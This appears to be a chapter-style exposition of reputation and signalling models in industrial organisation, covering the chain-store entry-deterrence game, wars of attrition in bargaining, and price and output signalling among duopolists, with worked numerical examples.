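The belief μ is the probability the entrants assign to the incumbent being tough. We number the entrants backwards, so entrant 1 is the last and entrant n has n − 1 others after it. In the equilibrium below, a tough incumbent always fights, so acquiescing proves that the incumbent is ordinary. Selten's argument applies from then on, and the incumbent earns 0 for the rest of the game.

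The solution starts with entrant 1. An ordinary incumbent will acquiesce, so the expected payoff from entry is b − μ, and entrant 1 enters if μ is below b.

Suppose entrant 2 has come in and the ordinary incumbent is deciding whether to fight. If μ is at least b, it always fights. Because both types would fight, the belief stays at μ, which is high enough to keep entrant 1 out, and the payoff a from keeping entrant 1 out exceeds the 1 lost by fighting. If μ is below b, neither pure choice is consistent with equilibrium. If the ordinary incumbent always fought, the belief would still be below b after a fight and entrant 1 would come in anyway, so it would gain nothing by fighting. If it always acquiesced, a single fight would convince entrant 1 that the incumbent was tough, so the ordinary type would want to fight.

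It must therefore randomise. It fights just often enough that a fight raises the belief to b, where entrant 1 is indifferent. Entrant 1 then stays out with probability 1/a, so the expected gain from deterring it equals the loss from fighting. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a fight is μ divided by the total probability of a fight, so that probability must be μ/b. Entrant 2's expected gain from entering is b − μ/b, so it enters if μ is below b².

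Each earlier market works the same way. With n entrants left, the entrant comes in if μ is below bⁿ. An ordinary incumbent fights for certain if μ is at least bⁿ⁻¹. Below that level it fights with probability μ(1 − bⁿ⁻¹)/[(1 − μ)bⁿ⁻¹], and a fight raises the belief to bⁿ⁻¹. The past matters only through the belief and the number of entrants left.

### A worked example: prior 1/10, entry gain 1/2

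Suppose there are ten entrants, b = 1/2, and the prior probability of a tough incumbent is 1/10. The entry thresholds are 1/2 for the last entrant, then 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 going backwards. The belief stays at 1/10 as long as nobody enters, which gives the following choices:

| Entrants left | Threshold bⁿ | Ordinary incumbent would fight with probability | Total probability of a fight | Entrant's expected gain from coming in | Entrant's choice |
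|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1/32 or less | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | stays out |
| 4 | 1/16 | 7/9 | 0.8 | −0.3 | stays out |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | comes in |

The first seven entrants stay out without a fight. Entrant 3 comes in because the belief that the incumbent is tough, 1/10, is below the entry threshold of 1/8. A tough incumbent fights, and an ordinary one fights with probability 1/3, so the total probability of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4. A fight raises the belief to 0.1/0.4 = 1/4, and giving in lowers it to 0. The probability-weighted average of these beliefs is 0.4 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 0 = 1/10, which must equal the prior for an outsider who knows the strategies.

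If the incumbent gives in, the last two entrants come in without resistance. If it fights, the belief of 1/4 leaves entrant 2 indifferent, which stays out with probability 1/a. If entrant 2 stays out, the belief remains at 1/4, below entrant 1's threshold of 1/2, so entrant 1 comes in. If entrant 2 comes in, an ordinary incumbent fights again with probability 1/3. The total probability of a fight is then 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, and a fight raises the belief to 1/2, which leaves entrant 1 indifferent.

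Let a be 2. The ordinary incumbent earns 2 from each of the first seven markets and an average of 0 from the last three, because it is indifferent whenever it has to respond to entry. Its expected total is 14.

With a fixed prior, every entrant would compare 1/10 with 1/2 and enter. The ordinary incumbent would gain nothing by fighting, because later entrants would learn nothing from it, and would earn 0 across all ten markets. If the entrants did learn but the incumbent cared only about the current market, the first entrant would enter, and the incumbent's response would reveal its type to the others. An ordinary incumbent would give in and lose the other nine markets. Both alternatives remove the incumbent's incentive to influence later entrants' beliefs, which accounts for the whole difference between 0 and 14.

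The prior can be much smaller than 1/10. If it is 1/1000, entrants stay out as long as at least ten of them remain, because (1/2)¹⁰ is 1/1024. Kreps and Wilson explain that an entrant comes in only if it expects a fight with probability b or less, so a fight multiplies the belief by at least 1/b. With b = 1/2, each fight at least doubles the belief, which can't continue for long because a probability can't exceed 1. The prior therefore determines how many markets at the end are open to entry, regardless of how many come before them. As the number of markets grows, the ordinary incumbent's average payoff approaches a for any prior above zero, but is 0 for a prior of exactly zero.

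If the discount factor δ is above 1/a, discounting changes only the entrants' mixing probabilities and leaves the thresholds the same. If δ is below 1/(a + 1), even permanent deterrence would not make up for the loss from one fight, so the ordinary incumbent acquiesces at once. With a = 2, these limits are 1/2 and 1/3.

### What entrants believe after a surprise

In this equilibrium, both types should fight early in the game, so acquiescing then is one of two moves that lead to off-path beliefs. Kreps and Wilson assume that it convinces everyone that the incumbent is ordinary.

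In the worked example, the deterrence survives as long as the belief after an early surrender is below 1/16. Surrendering would then bring in at least one more entrant than fighting would. The incumbent prefers to fight because the extra entry would cost it 2, while fighting costs 1. If the belief after a surrender were above 1/16, say 1/10 as before, the same entrants would stay out whatever the incumbent did, so it would give in and save the cost of fighting. The equilibrium would therefore fail under the passive conjectures from Rasmusen's entry example, which leave the belief unchanged after a surprise.

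The other surprise is a fight by an incumbent that has already given in. Suppose it acquiesces to entrant 3 and then fights entrant 2. In equilibrium, entrant 1 still believes that the incumbent is ordinary. The equilibrium would survive if the fight made entrant 1 somewhat doubtful, but not if entrant 1 put the probability of toughness above 1/2. Entrant 1 would then stay out, and an ordinary incumbent would want to fight entrant 2 to recover its lost reputation.

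Some off-path beliefs support a quite different outcome. With two entrants, b = 1/2 and a prior of 2/3, there is an equilibrium in which entrant 2 comes in, both types acquiesce, and entrant 1 stays out because its belief is still 2/3. If the incumbent fought, entrant 1 would lower its belief to 1/4 and come in. Each type does best to acquiesce given these beliefs, but the beliefs are perverse because fighting makes the incumbent seem less likely to be the type that enjoys fighting.

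Kreps and Wilson exclude such cases by requiring plausible beliefs: replacing an acquiescence with a fight in the history never lowers the belief. Under this restriction, all sequential equilibria have the same play on the path, except when the prior exactly equals one of the thresholds. The intuitive criterion also rules out the perverse equilibrium, because an ordinary incumbent could not gain by fighting entrant 2 however entrant 1 reacted, while a tough one could. Entrant 1 would therefore have to conclude that an incumbent who fought was tough.

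### Many degrees of toughness

It is awkward to describe a business as randomising with probability exactly 1/3. Milgrom and Roberts avoid randomisation by drawing the incumbent's cost of fighting from a continuous range. Each entrant also has a private alternative use for its money, and some would enter even if they were certain of a fight. There is also a small probability that the incumbent fights automatically, and another that it never fights.

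With n markets left, the incumbent fights if its cost is below a cutoff that rises with n. Entrants learn from a fight that the cost is below that market's cutoff. If the cutoff is 2 with six markets left and 1 with three left, an incumbent that fights in both shows first that its cost is below 2 and then that it is below 1. Entrants need to remember only the tightest bound so far, or the fact that the incumbent once gave in. Milgrom and Roberts call this summary the firm's reputation and use it as the state variable.

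The cutoff has a ceiling even if the number of markets is unlimited, because the incumbent has to keep fighting the entrants that cannot be deterred, which limits what a reputation is worth. If costs are measured in units of the profit from keeping one entrant out, and q is the share of entrants that come in even when they expect a certain fight, the highest cost at which an incumbent will ever fight is δ(1 − q)/[1 − δ(1 − q)]. With q = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, this is about 2.6, and it approaches 4 as the incumbent becomes perfectly patient.

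The main weakness of both 1982 models is that the modeller chooses which unusual types the entrants worry about. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a clever choice of small uncertainty could produce almost any outcome in a long game, and they say that the modeller cannot use game theory to make that choice. For example, a small chance that the incumbent likes fighting deters entry, but a small chance that it likes something else would create a different kind of reputation. In applied work, the case for a particular tough type therefore has to come from knowledge of the industry.

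### When outsiders also learn from the news

In both models, the entrants learn about the incumbent only from its moves. Real entrants also read company accounts, analysts' reports and court filings. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds a public signal about the incumbent's type at the end of every round, whether or not anybody entered. The tough type always fights. An ordinary incumbent earns a when an entrant stays out, 0 when it acquiesces and −x when it fights. Here b is the belief at which the last entrant breaks even, as in Kreps and Wilson's game.

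Each round has two cutoffs, eₙ and mₙ. The entrant comes in when its belief μ about the incumbent is below eₙ, and a fight raises any belief below mₙ to mₙ. When μ is below mₙ, an ordinary incumbent randomises so that the total probability of a fight is μ/mₙ. The entrant comes in if that probability is below b, so eₙ = b × mₙ. Kreps and Wilson's thresholds have the same structure, with mₙ = bⁿ⁻¹.

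The ordinary incumbent's value function is

Vₙ(μ) = 0 if μ ≤ eₙ

Vₙ(μ) = a + δE[Vₙ₋₁(μ′)] if μ > eₙ

where μ′ is the belief after the news and the expectation is that of an ordinary incumbent, who knows its own type. The value is 0 below the cutoff because the entrant comes in, and the incumbent can do no better than give in. The cutoff mₙ is the belief at which a fight just pays, so that δE[Vₙ₋₁(μ′)] = x when the news arrives at a belief of mₙ. If even a belief of 1 would not make a fight worth x, the ordinary incumbent acquiesces and mₙ is 1. These equations can be solved backwards from the last round, and both cutoffs rise as the end approaches.

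In Dilmé and Kolb's numerical example (b = 1/2, a = 1, x = 5 and δ = 0.95), an ordinary incumbent loses five times as much from a fight as it gains from keeping one entrant out. Preserving even a perfect reputation isn't worth that loss until at least six markets remain after the current one, so the ordinary incumbent gives in for certain in the last six markets. Kreps and Wilson found that, with payoffs like these and no news, entrants must remember recent rounds as well as the belief. With news, the belief and the number of markets left are enough, and all perfect Bayesian equilibria have the same cutoffs. News after a fight moves the belief above or below the next entrant's cutoff instead of leaving it exactly there. The chance that the next entrant stays out then rises smoothly with the belief after the fight, and the incumbent's indifference no longer depends on how entrants break ties.

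The news also hurts an ordinary incumbent. Hart and Rinott show that evidence raises the probability of the true type on average, so entrants tend to become less and less convinced that such a firm is tough. Fighting an entrant raises the firm's reputation, but later news tends to lower it again.

Whether deterrence survives in a very long game depends on how long the effect of one fight lasts. Consider an incumbent with a very low reputation. Since the entry cutoff is b times the belief that follows a fight, a fight keeps entrants out until the news has multiplied the odds of toughness by b or less. With b = 1/2, the news has to halve the odds. Let τ be the number of rounds this takes. The fight buys the markets in between, which are worth

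x̄ = a × E[δ + δ² + … + δ^(τ−1)]

Dilmé and Kolb prove that if x is at most x̄, the entry cutoff in the early rounds falls to zero as the game gets longer, and entrants stay out for any prior above zero. If x is above x̄, the cutoff stays above a fixed positive level, so the first entrant comes in whenever the prior is below that level, however many markets remain.

The average of τ depends on how informative the news is. Each round of news lowers the log of the odds, on average, by a quantity D called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the news looks for the two types. On average,

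E[τ] = [ln(1/b) + overshoot] / D

where the overshoot is the average amount by which the last piece of bad news carries the log odds past the mark.

In the example, each round's news is a number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.5. The mean is 1 if the incumbent is tough and 0 if it is ordinary. D is then 1/(2 × 1.5²) = 0.22, and the overshoot is at most 0.62. So τ averages at most (0.69 + 0.62)/0.22, or about 5.9 rounds, and a fight keeps entrants out of at most 4.9 markets on average. Since fighting costs 5, full deterrence fails. If the standard deviation were 3, D would be 0.056 and a fight would keep entrants out of at least 11 markets on average. A patient enough incumbent would then deter entry.

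This is why patience alone does not restore deterrence. Without news, a reputation lasts until near the end of the game, so its value grows without limit as the incumbent becomes more patient. With news, raising δ towards 1 reduces the discount on the markets that a fight protects but does not change their average number. The incumbent can fight again to rebuild a reputation that news has worn down, but at the cutoff the cost of doing so equals the benefit. As δ approaches 1, the highest cost at which deterrence survives therefore tends to a × (E[τ] − 1), which is finite.

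More precise news usually hurts the incumbent, but not always. If the news is extremely noisy, the random movement it adds to the belief can help an incumbent whose reputation is just below a cutoff. Even a strictly more informative signal can raise x̄ for an impatient incumbent, if the extra detail makes moderately bad news less likely to bring in the next entrant.

The result depends on the game having a last round and on the news being public. In an infinite game with the same moves, there is an equilibrium with full deterrence whatever the news, as long as permanent deterrence is worth the cost of a fight. Reputations can still wear away in infinite games if rivals observe actions imperfectly, but through a different mechanism. If only the entrants saw the news, the incumbent would have to infer their belief from their entry decisions, and each round would contain a further fixed-point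 problem.

### When both sides have something to hide

So far, the entrants have had no reputation of their own. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, a single entrant can enter the same market repeatedly, and it may also be tough, meaning that it gains from entering even when the incumbent fights. The state is now a pair of beliefs, μ about the incumbent and ν about the entrant.

An ordinary incumbent and an ordinary entrant then play a version of chicken, each pretending to be tough and hoping the other will give in first. Kreps and Wilson solve the game in continuous time, with payoffs accruing at a steady rate. When time t remains, an ordinary incumbent that keeps fighting loses 1 per unit of time, and wins a × t if the entrant withdraws. To keep the incumbent indifferent between fighting and giving in, the entrant must withdraw at the rate 1/(at). By the same argument, the incumbent must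 give in at the rate (1 − b)/(bt). As long as neither gives in, both beliefs rise. They must reach 1 at the same moment, so they lie on the curve μ = ν^(a(1−b)/b).

With a = 2 and b = 1/2, the curve is μ = ν². Suppose the priors are μ = 0.25 and ν = 0.2. The curve has ν = 0.5 at μ = 0.25, so the entrant starts out looking too weak. An ordinary entrant therefore withdraws immediately with probability 3/4. The entrant comes in with total probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.4, and entry raises the belief that it is tough to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The two then fight, and both beliefs climb until they reach 1 with a quarter of the time left. By then, any ordinary player has given in. If both are tough, they fight to the end.

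The war happens only if a reputation would be useful to both sides later. Kreps and Wilson also consider a series of entrants that have the same payoffs but only one chance each to enter. The first entrant then has little reason to pretend to be strong, and it nearly always stays out if it is weak.

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, apply the same reasoning to two people dividing a surplus. Each may be a committed type that always demands a fixed share and rejects anything less. An ordinary bargainer first chooses a committed type to imitate, and if the two demands are incompatible, each waits for the other to concede. Abreu and Gul derive this war of attrition from ordinary offers and counter-offers. As long as both sides can make offers frequently, the order and timing of offers do not affect what happens after the opening demands.

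Suppose each side demands 60 per cent and discounts the future at 10 per cent a month. Conceding gives a player 0.4 now, so the player loses 0.04 for each month of waiting. If the other side concedes first, the player gets 0.2 more. The other side must therefore concede at a rate of 0.04/0.2 = 0.2 a month to keep the player indifferent between conceding and waiting.

A war of attrition between two bargainers has many equilibria without committed types. Adding committed types leaves only one, because the probabilities that each bargainer is committed must reach 1 at the same time. If everyone became sure that bargainer 1 was committed before they were sure about bargainer 2, an ordinary bargainer 2 would give up at that moment. Bargainer 1 would foresee this and stop conceding shortly before, so bargainer 2 would no longer be indifferent between conceding and waiting in the time leading up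 to it.

Let player 1 be committed with probability 0.2 and player 2 with probability 0.1. At a concession rate of 0.2 a month, the belief that player 1 is committed would reach 1 after 8 months, and the belief that player 2 is committed after 11.5. To make both reach 1 at the same time, player 2 concedes immediately with probability 1/2, which doubles the belief that it is committed if it doesn't concede. An ordinary player 1 expects 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and an ordinary player 2 expects 0.4. The remaining 0.1 is lost to delay. As the probabilities of commitment go to zero, the delay disappears. In that limit, if each side can choose from a wide enough range of demands, the shares are inversely proportional to the discount rates, so a player whose discount rate is half the other's gets two thirds.

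### One reputation, two opponents

A stronger reputation for toughness helps a player in these bargaining models, but *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) shows that it can hurt a player who bargains with two opponents at once, as a government in default does with two groups of creditors. A central player, C, has separate disputes with A and B, and everyone sees every concession. C is committed in both disputes or in neither, so if C gives in to A, B learns that C is not committed, and C has to give in to B immediately as well.

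The spillover matters only if A or B is the player most likely to be committed. Suppose the probabilities of commitment are 0.4 for A, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for B, each dispute is worth 1, and the winner gets 60 per cent of it. If the disputes were separate, C would immediately concede to A with probability 1/2, and B would immediately concede to C with the same probability. C would expect 0.4 from the dispute with A and 0.5 from the one with B, or 0.9 in total.

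With public concessions, A waits at first while B and C concede gradually. Waiting delays C's settlement in both disputes, but at this stage only a concession by B can reward C for waiting. B must therefore concede twice as fast as in a separate dispute. In general, the factor is 1 plus the ratio of the value of the dispute with A to the value of the dispute with B. The belief about B therefore rises faster, and with these numbers the beliefs about B and C reach 0.4 at the same moment without anyone conceding immediately. C loses the benefit of B's early concession and expects 0.8 in total. A's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to about 0.44, and B still gets 0.4.

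If the dispute with A is three times as valuable, the belief about B rises faster still, and C falls behind unless it concedes to both opponents at the start with probability 0.29. This raises B's expected payoff to 0.46, so B, the weakest player, gains because C has more at stake elsewhere. C's loss persists as the chances of commitment become small, provided their ratios stay the same. Hiding who conceded still leaves the disputes partly linked. When Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser let the outsider see only that the other two have settled, the settlement is itself evidence that C may have been flexible, and it can cause C to concede at once in the remaining dispute.

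## Rivals who can see each other's prices or outputs

In the entry game, the incumbent revealed something about itself only when a rival entered, and it could only fight or give in. Firms that already share a market reveal something in every round and can choose from a range of outputs or prices. They also have no committed type to imitate, so a high-cost firm can only try to pass for a low-cost one. A low-cost firm that expects this will change its behaviour to stay distinguishable.

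### The duopoly over two rounds

In the running duopoly example, the price is 10 minus total output, firm 1's cost is 2, and firm 2's cost is 1 or 3 with equal probability and never changes. Suppose the firms compete for two rounds, see each other's outputs after the first, and do not discount second-round profits (δ = 1).

The last round is the one-shot game played with firm 1's belief μ after the first round. A high-cost firm 2 earns 4 in that round if firm 1 knows its cost, and 49/9 if firm 1 wrongly thinks the cost is low. Misleading firm 1 raises firm 2's last-round profit by 13/9, or about 1.44.

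If the firms play the first round as a one-shot game, firm 1 produces 8/3, and firm 2 produces 19/6 if its cost is low or 13/6 if its cost is high. Firm 2's profit falls by the square of any departure from its best output, so a high-cost firm 2 that produces 19/6 loses 1 in the first round. It gains 13/9 later because firm 1 believes its cost is low. A high-cost firm 2 will therefore copy the low-cost output, and firm 1 can no longer treat 19/6 as proof of a low cost.

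A low-cost firm 2 can still separate itself by producing so much that copying does not pay. Three conditions fix the outputs:

- A high-cost firm 2 reveals its cost anyway, so it makes its best reply: q_H = (7 − q₁)/2.
- Copying costs exactly what it gains: (q_L − q_H)² = 13/9, so q_L is about 1.20 above q_H.
- Firm 1 replies to the average output of the two types: q₁ = (8 − (q_L + q_H)/2)/2.

Firm 1 takes any output of at least q_L as a sign of a low cost and anything smaller as a sign of a high one. The solution differs from one-shot play as follows:

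| | One-shot play | First of two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's output | 2.67 | 2.60 |
| Firm 2's output, cost 3 | 2.17 | 2.20 |
| Firm 2's output, cost 1 | 3.17 | 3.40 |
| Expected price | 4.67 | 4.60 |
| Firm 1's expected profit | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| Firm 2's profit, cost 3 | 4.69 | 4.84 |
| Firm 2's profit, cost 1 | 10.03 | 10.20 |

Signalling costs the low-cost firm very little. Its best reply to firm 1's output of 2.60 would be 3.20, and producing 3.40 instead lowers its profit by only 0.04. It more than recovers this because firm 1 expects more output from its rival and produces less. The net loss falls entirely on firm 1, which has nothing to signal.

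Over both rounds, a low-cost firm 2 earns 21.31, compared with 21.14 if it had ignored the effect of its output on firm 1's belief, and 20.06 if firm 1 had kept its prior throughout. A high-cost firm 2 earns 8.84, 8.69 and 9.39 in the same three cases, so it would prefer a rival that never learned. Discounting weakens the high-cost firm's motive to copy the low-cost firm's output. If δ is below 9/13, or about 0.69, copying is unprofitable and the one-shot outputs separate the types without distortion.

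### Why the cheapest separation

In a separating equilibrium, a low-cost firm 2 can produce anything from 3.40 to about 4.86. If it had to produce more than that to reveal its cost, it would rather make its best reply and let firm 1 think its cost is high.

The more expensive equilibria depend on odd off-path beliefs. Suppose firm 1 expects an output of 4 from a low-cost rival and treats anything less, such as 3.6, as a sign of high cost. A high-cost firm 2 would lose 1.73 by producing 3.6 and could gain at most 1.44, so it would never choose that output. Under the intuitive criterion, firm 1 must therefore conclude that a rival producing 3.6 has a low cost. A low-cost firm 2 can then cut its output from 4 to 3.6 and save 0.41. The same argument applies until its output reaches the cheapest level that deters a high-cost firm from copying it.

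The criterion also rules out pooling, in which both types produce 3 in the first round and firm 1 learns nothing. A high-cost firm that produced 3.4 instead of 3 would lose 0.76 and could gain at most 0.75 from looking low-cost. A low-cost firm would gain in both rounds by producing 3.4, so it would switch.

Spector (2021), in *Market share transparency, signaling and welfare*, proves a similar result for a two-round duopoly in which both firms have private costs. Only one equilibrium satisfies the criterion, and in it different types produce different outputs. If the possible costs are far enough apart, each type produces its one-shot output. In the running duopoly, the gap between the two possible costs must be at least 8/3, because the one-shot outputs are then too far apart for either type to gain by copying the other.

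Spector also explains why a small cost difference can cause a large distortion. A firm's gain from misleading a rival is roughly proportional to the cost gap, but its loss from copying the other type's output grows with the square of the change in output. The two types' outputs must therefore differ by roughly the square root of the cost gap, which is much larger than the gap itself when the gap is small.

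Suppose firm 2's cost is either 1.99 or 2.01. The one-shot outputs would differ by 0.01, but separation requires a difference of 0.13. The expected first-round price falls by 0.041, more than half the 0.067 fall in the original example, where the cost gap is a hundred times as wide.

Spector examines whether firms should be able to see each other's market shares. If demand is so noisy that firms can learn almost nothing about a rival's output from the price, publishing market shares makes signalling possible. In the quantity model, publication always raises total surplus, the combined benefit to consumers and firms. Its effect on consumers varies, because they gain from the extra output in the first round but lose slightly in the second, when the firms know each other's costs. In the running duopoly example, consumers gain 0.42 in the first round and lose 0.07 in the second.

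### Prices instead of outputs

Firms that set outputs want to look low-cost to their rivals, while firms that sell differentiated products and set prices want to look high-cost. A rival that believes a firm has low costs expects it to produce a lot, and so produces less itself. A rival that believes a firm has high costs expects it to charge a high price, and so charges more itself. Both responses benefit the firm. In these cases, economists call outputs strategic substitutes and prices strategic complements.

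If costs stay the same but each firm sells 3 units plus the difference between its rival's price and its own, then in one-shot play firm 1 charges 5 and firm 2 charges 4.50 if its cost is low or 5.50 if its cost is high. This time the low-cost firm is tempted to copy the high-cost firm. Charging 5.50 would lower its profit by 1 in the first round but raise it by 2.33 in the second, because firm 1 would charge 5.33 instead of 4.67.

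In the least-cost separating equilibrium, a low-cost firm 2 charges 4.59, a high-cost firm 2 charges 6.12, and firm 1 charges 5.18. Every price and every firm's first-round profit is higher than in one-shot play. Firm 1 has nothing to signal, but it raises its price because it expects firm 2 to charge more, which in turn makes a higher price profitable for firm 2.

Whether a firm uses its price to signal a high or a low cost depends on what it wants others to do. In Milgrom and Roberts's (1982) limit-pricing model, an incumbent monopolist may cut its price to look low-cost and so deter a potential entrant. Bagwell and Ramey (1988), in *Advertising and limit pricing*, let the incumbent signal with advertising as well. The incumbent then acts as it would if its cost were lower and everyone knew it, charging a lower price and doing more of the advertising that raises demand. It does not spend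 on advertising that has no effect on demand.

In George Mailath's 1989 model, two firms sell imperfect substitutes and face linear demand. Each firm's cost is private and stays the same in both rounds. Each firm signals to the other by raising its price in the first round, so that its rival will expect high prices in the second. In Spector's version, which has two cost types, firms also raise their first-round prices, and publishing market shares hurts consumers in both rounds. Total surplus may still rise, because signalling widens the price difference between a high-cost and a low-cost firm and moves sales to the low-cost firm.

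### Costs that drift

When costs are fixed, signalling ends as soon as the types separate, and the firms then compete as usual with known costs. Adding rounds to the quantity duopoly therefore makes only the first round more extreme. If the firms met ten times and firm 1 never revised its belief after the first round, a high-cost firm 2 would gain nine times as much from copying the low-cost type as it would in two rounds. A low-cost firm 2 would then have to produce about 6.2 in the first round, at a price of about 2.

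Mester (1992), in *Perpetual Signalling with Imperfectly Correlated Costs*, argued that signalling matters in practice only if it continues, and modelled continued signalling by letting costs change between rounds. Even if a firm's output reveals its exact cost in one round, its rival is unsure of the cost in the next, so the firm has a reason to signal again. In Mester's model, firms set quantities for three rounds and overproduce in the first two.

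Sweeting, Tao and Yao (2024), in *Dynamic Oligopoly Pricing with Asymmetric Information*, extend the idea to long games and ordinary models of consumer demand. Each firm's marginal cost lies in a known interval and drifts independently of the other firms' costs, and a high cost in one round makes a high cost more likely in the next. Firms set prices at the same time and then see each other's prices. The equilibria are separating in every round, so rivals can work out a firm's current cost from its price. That cost determines their belief about the firm's cost in the next round, which is a distribution over possible costs. In a duopoly, the public state is therefore two numbers, the last revealed cost of each firm.

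### The equation for the price

The central object in the model is a signalling payoff function, which Mailath also used. It gives the expected total payoff of a firm whose true cost is c, if it charges p and its rival ends the round believing that its cost is ĉ:

Π(c, ĉ, p) = E[profit this round at price p] + δE[V(c, ĉ)]

V is the value of starting the next round with true cost c and believed cost ĉ. The belief is a separate argument of V, so p directly affects only this round's profit.

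Let P(c) be the price that a firm with cost c charges in equilibrium. If it charges P(ĉ) instead, its rival will believe ĉ. Choosing a price therefore amounts to choosing which cost to be taken for, and the firm picks ĉ to maximise Π(c, ĉ, P(ĉ)). In equilibrium the best choice must be the truth, so the derivative with respect to ĉ is zero at ĉ = c:

Π₂ + Π₃P′(c) = 0, which gives P′(c) = −Π₂/Π₃

Π₂ and Π₃ are the derivatives of Π with respect to its second and third arguments. Π₂ is the future gain from rivals believing the firm's cost is slightly higher. Π₃ is the effect of a slightly higher price on current profit, which is negative once the price exceeds the level that maximizes current profit.

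The equation also needs a starting point, which is the price charged by a firm with the lowest possible cost. Rivals will recognise this firm's cost, and no belief could be worse for it, so it has no reason to distort its price. It charges the price that maximises its current profit, where Π₃ = 0. The pricing rule is therefore vertical at the lowest cost, and a small increase in cost above the minimum produces a much larger increase in price, which is the square-root effect again.

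The equation gives a firm's unique separating reply to its rival's pricing rule if four conditions hold. Current profit must have a single peak in the firm's own price, and a price rise must cost less profit when the firm's cost is higher, which is natural because each lost sale was earning less. The other two conditions can fail:

- **Belief monotonicity:** a firm's future profit must always rise when rivals think its cost is higher, for any given true cost.
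- **Single crossing:** a firm with a higher cost must always be more willing to raise its price in return for a higher believed cost.

Without single crossing, a low-cost firm might lose less profit than a high-cost firm by charging a high price, so rivals could not infer high costs from a high price. The conditions guarantee that each firm has a unique response to its rivals' strategies, but not that an equilibrium exists. In the working-paper version, Sweeting, Tao and Yao (2021) prove that a unique equilibrium exists for a duopoly with linear demand and a narrow enough range of costs. For other cases, they solve the game numerically and check the conditions at the solution.

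### Five cents of uncertainty

In the main example, two firms have costs between $8.00 and $8.05, and most customers who leave one firm go to the other. Costs are only moderately persistent. A firm with the highest cost has a 68 per cent chance of being in the upper half of the range in the next round. If a firm proves that its cost is $8.05 rather than $8.00, its rival's forecast of that firm's cost in the next round rises by only about one cent.

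In the last round, no firm signals, and the average price is $22.62, the same as if costs were public. One round earlier, a firm with a cost of $8.025 that expects its rival not to signal will charge $22.76. This lowers its current profit by only $0.00070 per potential customer, because profit is nearly flat around its peak. If the firm charged its short-run best price instead, its rival would infer a cost of $8.0002, and avoiding that inference is worth $0.00079.

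The rival has the same incentive, and each firm's higher price raises the other's best price. Going further back, the average price keeps rising, and it settles at about $24.70, or 9 per cent above the last-round level. The standard deviation of each firm's price is 47 cents, although its cost never varies by more than five. Sweeting and colleagues also vary the cost process, and the average prices are:

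| Rounds still to come | Costs $8.00–8.05 | Costs $8.00–8.075 | Costs $8.00–8.15 | Costs $8.00–8.50, with shocks ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $22.62 | $22.63 | $22.67 | $22.84 |
| 1 | $22.88 | $23.05 | $23.43 | $23.56 |
| 3 | $23.85 | $24.88 | $26.89 | $24.47 |
| 6 | $24.55 | $26.28 | $29.18 | $24.82 |
| 9 | $24.68 | $26.50 | no solution | $24.86 |
| No last round | $24.71 | $26.45 | no solution | $24.88 |

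Each signal affects the rival's behaviour only in the next round, so the size of the effect comes from feedback. The rival responds to the price it expects the firm to set, and that price varies more with the firm's cost in earlier rounds, because the firm is still signalling then.

We can roughly calculate the climb from the spread, which is the difference between the prices of the highest- and lowest-cost firms. The gain from looking high-cost is proportional to next round's spread, and the loss from copying a high-cost firm's price is proportional to the square of this round's. So if next round's spread is some fraction of its long-run level, this round's is the square root of that fraction. Working backwards, the fraction rises quickly towards 1, for example from 0.125 to 0.35, then 0.59, 0.77, 0.88 and 0.94.

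The simulated average prices follow almost the same path. In the baseline column, the price increase is 12.5 per cent of its long-run level with one round to come, 36 per cent with two, 59 per cent with three and 93 per cent with six.

On this reasoning, the width of the cost range affects how fast prices climb but has little effect on their long-run level, which depends on how persistent costs are. The last column is consistent with this. Its range is ten times as wide as the baseline's, with the same persistence, and long-run prices differ by less than 20 cents. In the two middle columns, the range is wider but the shocks are no larger, so costs are more persistent and prices climb much further. Similarly, in the chain-store game, any positive prior, however small, led to deterrence if the game was long enough.

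However, the result requires each firm to infer its rival's cost from the rival's price to within a fraction of a cent, and to know that the rival is doing the same. An executive who thought that a rival had misjudged the market would not draw the inference that makes a price of $22.76 worthwhile.

### When separation breaks down

In the column for costs of $8.00–8.15, there is no solution with nine rounds to come, because prices rise so far that the conditions fail. An example in the online appendices to Sweeting, Tao and Yao (2023) shows how this happens. Each firm's cost is either $8.00 or $8.075 and stays the same with probability 0.99, so signals are very informative and firms have a strong incentive to send them.

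With six rounds left, the rival is charging around $30, well above the short-run level. At such prices, a firm facing an expensive rival can gain a lot by cutting its price, since it can win customers who would otherwise buy nothing. It also gains less by signalling, because the rival's next price depends less on what the rival believes. A high-cost firm therefore charges less when it thinks its rival's cost is high than when it thinks that cost is low.

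One round earlier, a firm facing a probably high-cost rival would want the rival to think the firm's cost was low. Belief monotonicity then fails, so the method cannot continue. Sweeting and colleagues say that other kinds of equilibria may exist but that they do not know how to find them.

The appendices also show that the effects of signalling depend on where lost customers go. If 60 per cent of them switch to the rival and the rest stop buying, separating equilibria disappear once the probability of an unchanged cost exceeds 0.65, and the price effects are small below that threshold. If nearly all of them switch to the rival, signalling can raise prices by more than 20 per cent. Large effects therefore require customers to have few alternatives outside the market.

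Firms may also pool when costs never change and the game has no last round. Sweeting, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Output Signaling in Oligopoly*, consider a merger that may have cut the merged firm's cost from 20 to 1. Only the merged firm knows whether it did. It has one remaining rival, whose cost is 16, and the price is 100 minus twice total output.

If the merger saved nothing, the merged firm can still produce 19, the output of a firm with a cost of 1, and earn 361 a round. It could earn 406 once by cutting its output, but the rival would then learn that the merger saved nothing and expand, leaving the merged firm with 321 in every later round. It therefore keeps producing 19 if δ is at least 0.53. In the two-round duopoly, a merged firm that did cut its cost would have reason to set itself apart from one that didn't. Here it has none, because its rival already produces as little as it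 would if it knew the cost had fallen.

### More than two firms

When firms set prices, the effect of signalling on those prices shrinks quickly as the number of firms grows. With three firms and the baseline costs, Sweeting, Tao and Yao find an average price of $19.89, compared with $19.20 without signalling. With more firms, each one receives a smaller share of the benefit from raising its rivals' prices, and those prices respond less to what any one firm does.

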